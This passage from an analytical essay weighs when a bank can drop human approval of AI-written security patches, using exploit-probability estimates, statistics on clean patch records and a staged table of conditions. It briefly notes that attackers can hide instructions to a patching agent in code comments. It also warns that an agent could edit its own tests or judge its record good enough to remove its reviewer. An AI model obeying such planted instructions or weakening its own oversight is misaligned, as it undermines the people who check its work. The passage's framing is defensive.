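The slowest human checks should come before a patch is published, when delay is less risky. If the bank's own agent finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, h is low until someone else finds it. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it and h rises. A maintainer can therefore spend a few days checking a patch for a secret flaw at less risk than the bank can spend the same time installing the published version.

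To estimate h for a published flaw, the bank could start with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the chance that attackers will exploit it somewhere within 30 days. An EPSS probability of 3% is roughly 0.1% a day. Czarniak suggests using EPSS as part of a broader score out of 100:

0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure of the system + 0.4 × threat

Suppose the parser's flaw has a CVSS score of 9, which counts as 90. The flaw would score 88 on an internet-facing machine that holds customer data (100) if a demonstration of the attack had been published (75). It would score 38 on an internal machine with no sensitive data (25) if the attack were only theoretical (25). The score helps the bank decide which flaw to patch first, but the bank can't use it as h because it isn't a probability.

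So far, flaws that AI systems find don't seem to have a higher h. Garrity counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that AI had helped to find (1.3%), which is close to the overall rate. But E may be larger, because half the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because people point AI agents at sensitive systems.

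### How the average time to exploit can be negative

Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). It was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

The clock starts when the supplier releases a patch, so an attack before the patch counts as a negative number. A few early attacks can pull the mean down a long way. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth flaw 88 days before it. The mean is:

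(9 × 2 − 88) / 10 = −7 days

In this invented case, a bank that installed every patch within a day would have patched before the attack nine times out of ten. Early attacks were much more common in Mandiant's real data. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers had used 97 (70%) of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 before a patch existed. On average, exploitation that year still came five days after the patch, presumably because some attacks came much later.

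The mean also leaves out every flaw that was never exploited, so it is a poor guide to the chance that attackers will exploit a particular flaw. Only attacks that come after the patch is ready affect h·T·E, because changing the approval process can't speed up a patch that doesn't exist yet.

Installing a patch quickly is still useful when attacks began before its release, because more attackers often follow. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. A bank that installed the patches immediately would have had some protection from those three.

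A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix's NetScaler equipment in September, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Kutscher describes a hidden program, BRICKSTORM, that routinely survives restarts and standard repairs and has stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would have no record of how the program got in.

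Patching, even if instant, also does nothing about the many attacks that don't use a software flaw. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions where Mandiant could identify the entry method. In others, they deceived staff by phone, for example, or used access that another group had already gained.

### How many clean patches are enough

To remove approval safely, the bank needs evidence that p is low. It can collect this evidence while approval is still in place by recording every patch that reviewers reject as harmful and every patch that causes damage after installation.

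Suppose the bank tries n patches and none is harmful. If the true chance of harm is p, and the patches are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the record, which is called the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean patches, for example, p could still be as high as about 3%.

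In the one-day example, review breaks even when p × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $22,000, so p = 0.88%. The bank would need about 340 clean patches (3/0.0088) to be confident that review costs more than it saves. If one patch in that trial were harmful, the bank would need about 540 patches in total. With a rollback that limits B to $500,000, the break-even p is 8.8%, and about 34 clean patches would be enough.

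Few patching tools are likely to pass such a trial without additional tests. In Team Atlanta's study, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Not all of those would be harmful, but if p were 20%, review would be worthwhile in the example even if it took more than three weeks.

Even 340 clean patches may be weaker evidence than they appear, for several reasons.

*The model may change.* A bank that installs 1,000 patches a year would need about four months to collect a record of 340 patches. Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners two months after a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the patching tool switches to a new model, the record collected with the old one may no longer apply. The bank could run the new model on old flaws whose correct patches it knows, which is quicker than collecting a new record but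 tests less.

*The patches may be too alike.* If 300 of the 340 only updated version numbers, they would provide little evidence about changes to payment processing. Many patches could also share the same mistake, so the bank should keep a separate count for each kind of patch it wants to exempt from approval.

*Severe harms may be too rare to show up.* Suppose one patch in 2,000 would cause a $100 million loss. The bank would have an 84% chance of seeing no such loss in 340 patches. Yet a review that caught half of the harmful patches would save an average of $25,000 per patch reviewed, and that saving alone would pay for a one-day review.

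*Some harm goes unnoticed.* A patch that corrupts old records, for example, could look clean for months. If the bank detects only half of its harmful patches, it needs about 680 apparently clean ones to reach the same confidence.

The calculation also assumes that harm is accidental. Czarniak warns that attackers can hide instructions to an agent in source-code comments or third-party components. An attacker could leave the first 340 patches alone and interfere with the next one.

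### The case for autonomous patching

Shailesh Athalye of Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, argues that people can no longer manage vulnerabilities fast enough. He wants to eliminate the handoffs between detection, triage, investigation and change management, and says autonomous repair is the only way to cope with the number of flaws that AI will find. He would still check which flaws attackers could exploit in the customer's own systems, then test the patches before installing them automatically. He would use other protections where a patch was unavailable or impractical.

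Athalye estimates that less than 1% of exposures need fixing. If so, a bank with 1,000 patches waiting would need fewer than ten of them, and a person could review those quickly. This weakens the argument that there are too many urgent patches for people to approve. But the estimate may be too low for a bank, because attackers can combine several minor flaws.

The economic case for removing approval is stronger for routine patches. Suppose p is 0.5% and a rollback limits B to $500,000. Review is then worth $1,250, which is less than the $2,000 the reviewer's work costs, even if it causes no delay. For 900 such patches a year, the bank would spend $1.8 million on reviews to save about $1.1 million. It could instead put those reviewers on call for the urgent patches.

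The speed of attackers inside a network is another argument for automation. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike data showing that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another. A person who has to find a manager first may not stop them in time. This is a good reason to isolate a compromised machine automatically, but not to install patches without approval, since a patch doesn't remove the intruder. Czarniak supports automatic containment, but only through fixed procedures that staff have tested in advance. A model may recommend what to do, but should not improvise the response.

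Removing approval also does not shorten delays at other stages. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

### The case for keeping approval

Leano argues that no company would want an AI system to change its live software unsupervised, and he compares skipping human review to gambling. He has a commercial interest in this view because Xint sells a product built around human review.

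An outside tool can't test a patch unless it can build and run the customer's software, which often depends on many other components. Setting up a suitable copy usually takes manual work. Many programs also have tests that were already failing before the patch, sometimes at random, so it is hard to determine whether the patch broke anything. A bank that can't test patches reliably doesn't have the evidence to remove human approval, however good the model is.

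Leano's argument is much weaker for a bank with reliable tests, a staged rollout and a rehearsed rollback. Leano also doesn't weigh the risk of skipping review against the risk of leaving a flaw open for five days while a patch waits for approval.

Czarniak wants human judgment for flaws that depend on how a business works, but he warns that manually reviewing every finding would lead to burnout and alarm fatigue. A tired reviewer catches fewer harmful patches, which lowers q in the rule. If review caught only 10% of harmful patches, it would be worth $10,000 in the original example, less than half the cost of a one-day review. Requiring approval for fewer patches could therefore make each approval more valuable.

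Another reason to keep human approval is that someone must be accountable for the result. But a person can take that responsibility by approving a narrow class of patches in advance instead of signing each one. Czarniak recommends tying each agent's identity to a human controller so that its actions can always be traced to a person.

### Conditions for removing approval

The rule shows what has to be true before a bank can remove approval.

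*Mechanical confirmation* shows that the flaw is real. If the finding is false, a patch prevents no attack but could still cause harm.

Independent tests lower the chance that a patch is harmful (p) before the bank decides whether it needs human review. If one test catches half of the harmful patches, p falls from 2% to 1%, and a one-day review is worth $25,000, just above its $22,000 cost. If another test catches half of the remaining harmful patches, p falls to 0.5% and review is worth $12,500, so the bank can drop it. This works only if the tests catch different faults and the agent that writes the patch cannot change them.

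*Reversibility and limited reach* both lower B. If losses are proportional to the payments affected, a fault that would cost $5 million across all payments costs about $50,000 if the bank catches it while it affects only 1% of them. The bank must be able to undo the harm a faulty patch causes as well as the patch itself.

*Monitoring* makes a small B realistic, because a rollback is of little use if nobody notices the fault. Monitoring also makes the record of clean patches more trustworthy.

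No term in the rule represents an *accountable owner*, but someone has to estimate the figures, receive the alerts and restore approval when conditions change. The bank should require approval again after any new model, weakened test or harmful patch, until it has fresh evidence.

Applied to the whole process, these conditions allow much more automation at the start than at the end:

| Stage | Prior approval can go when | Approval should stay for |
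|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent works on a sealed copy with invented data and a spending limit | Tests on live systems, wider scope, or access to confidential files |
| Confirmation | A sanitizer or a written rule gives a result that anyone can repeat | Flaws that depend on what the organisation intends |
| Triage | The system only sorts findings, and people audit a random sample | Dismissing a serious finding, or publishing an unpatched flaw |
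| Patch writing | The agent can propose changes but can't install them | Changes to intended behaviour or to who may do what |
| Testing | The tests come from a separate source, and the patch-writing agent can't edit them | Removing a test, or accepting a patch that fails one |
| Installation | The patch belongs to a class with a good record, and the rollout is small, monitored and reversible | Irreversible or safety-critical changes, or signs of a break-in |

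The bank can use supervision with veto as a middle option between approval and full autonomy. In the original example, a one-hour notice before installation costs about $830 in expected losses, compared with $20,000 for a day's wait. The notice is useful only if someone who understands the patch is awake to read it. Once the bank has experience with a class of patches, it could replace the veto with an audit after installation.

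### Where approval must stay

Approval must stay where one bad patch could cause a very large, irreversible loss. If B were $500 million and the other figures in the one-day example stayed the same, the break-even p would fall to 0.0088%, and the bank would need about 34,000 clean patches to show that it could do without review. The bank would almost certainly change models, or its own software, before it had that many comparable results.

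Patches for infusion pumps, power-station controllers and non-upgradeable smart contracts belong in this group. An attack on these systems could do as much harm as a bad patch, so a long approval process isn't safe either. Compensating measures can reduce h during the review, and having a qualified approver on call can shorten T.

Some decisions need a person because tests can't settle them, such as whether the parser should refuse or shorten an overlong note. Permission must also come from a person. Even an agent with a perfect record can't authorise itself to test another company's server or open a client's sealed file. It also shouldn't decide that its record is good enough to remove its reviewer, because it could then weaken the checks meant to catch its mistakes.
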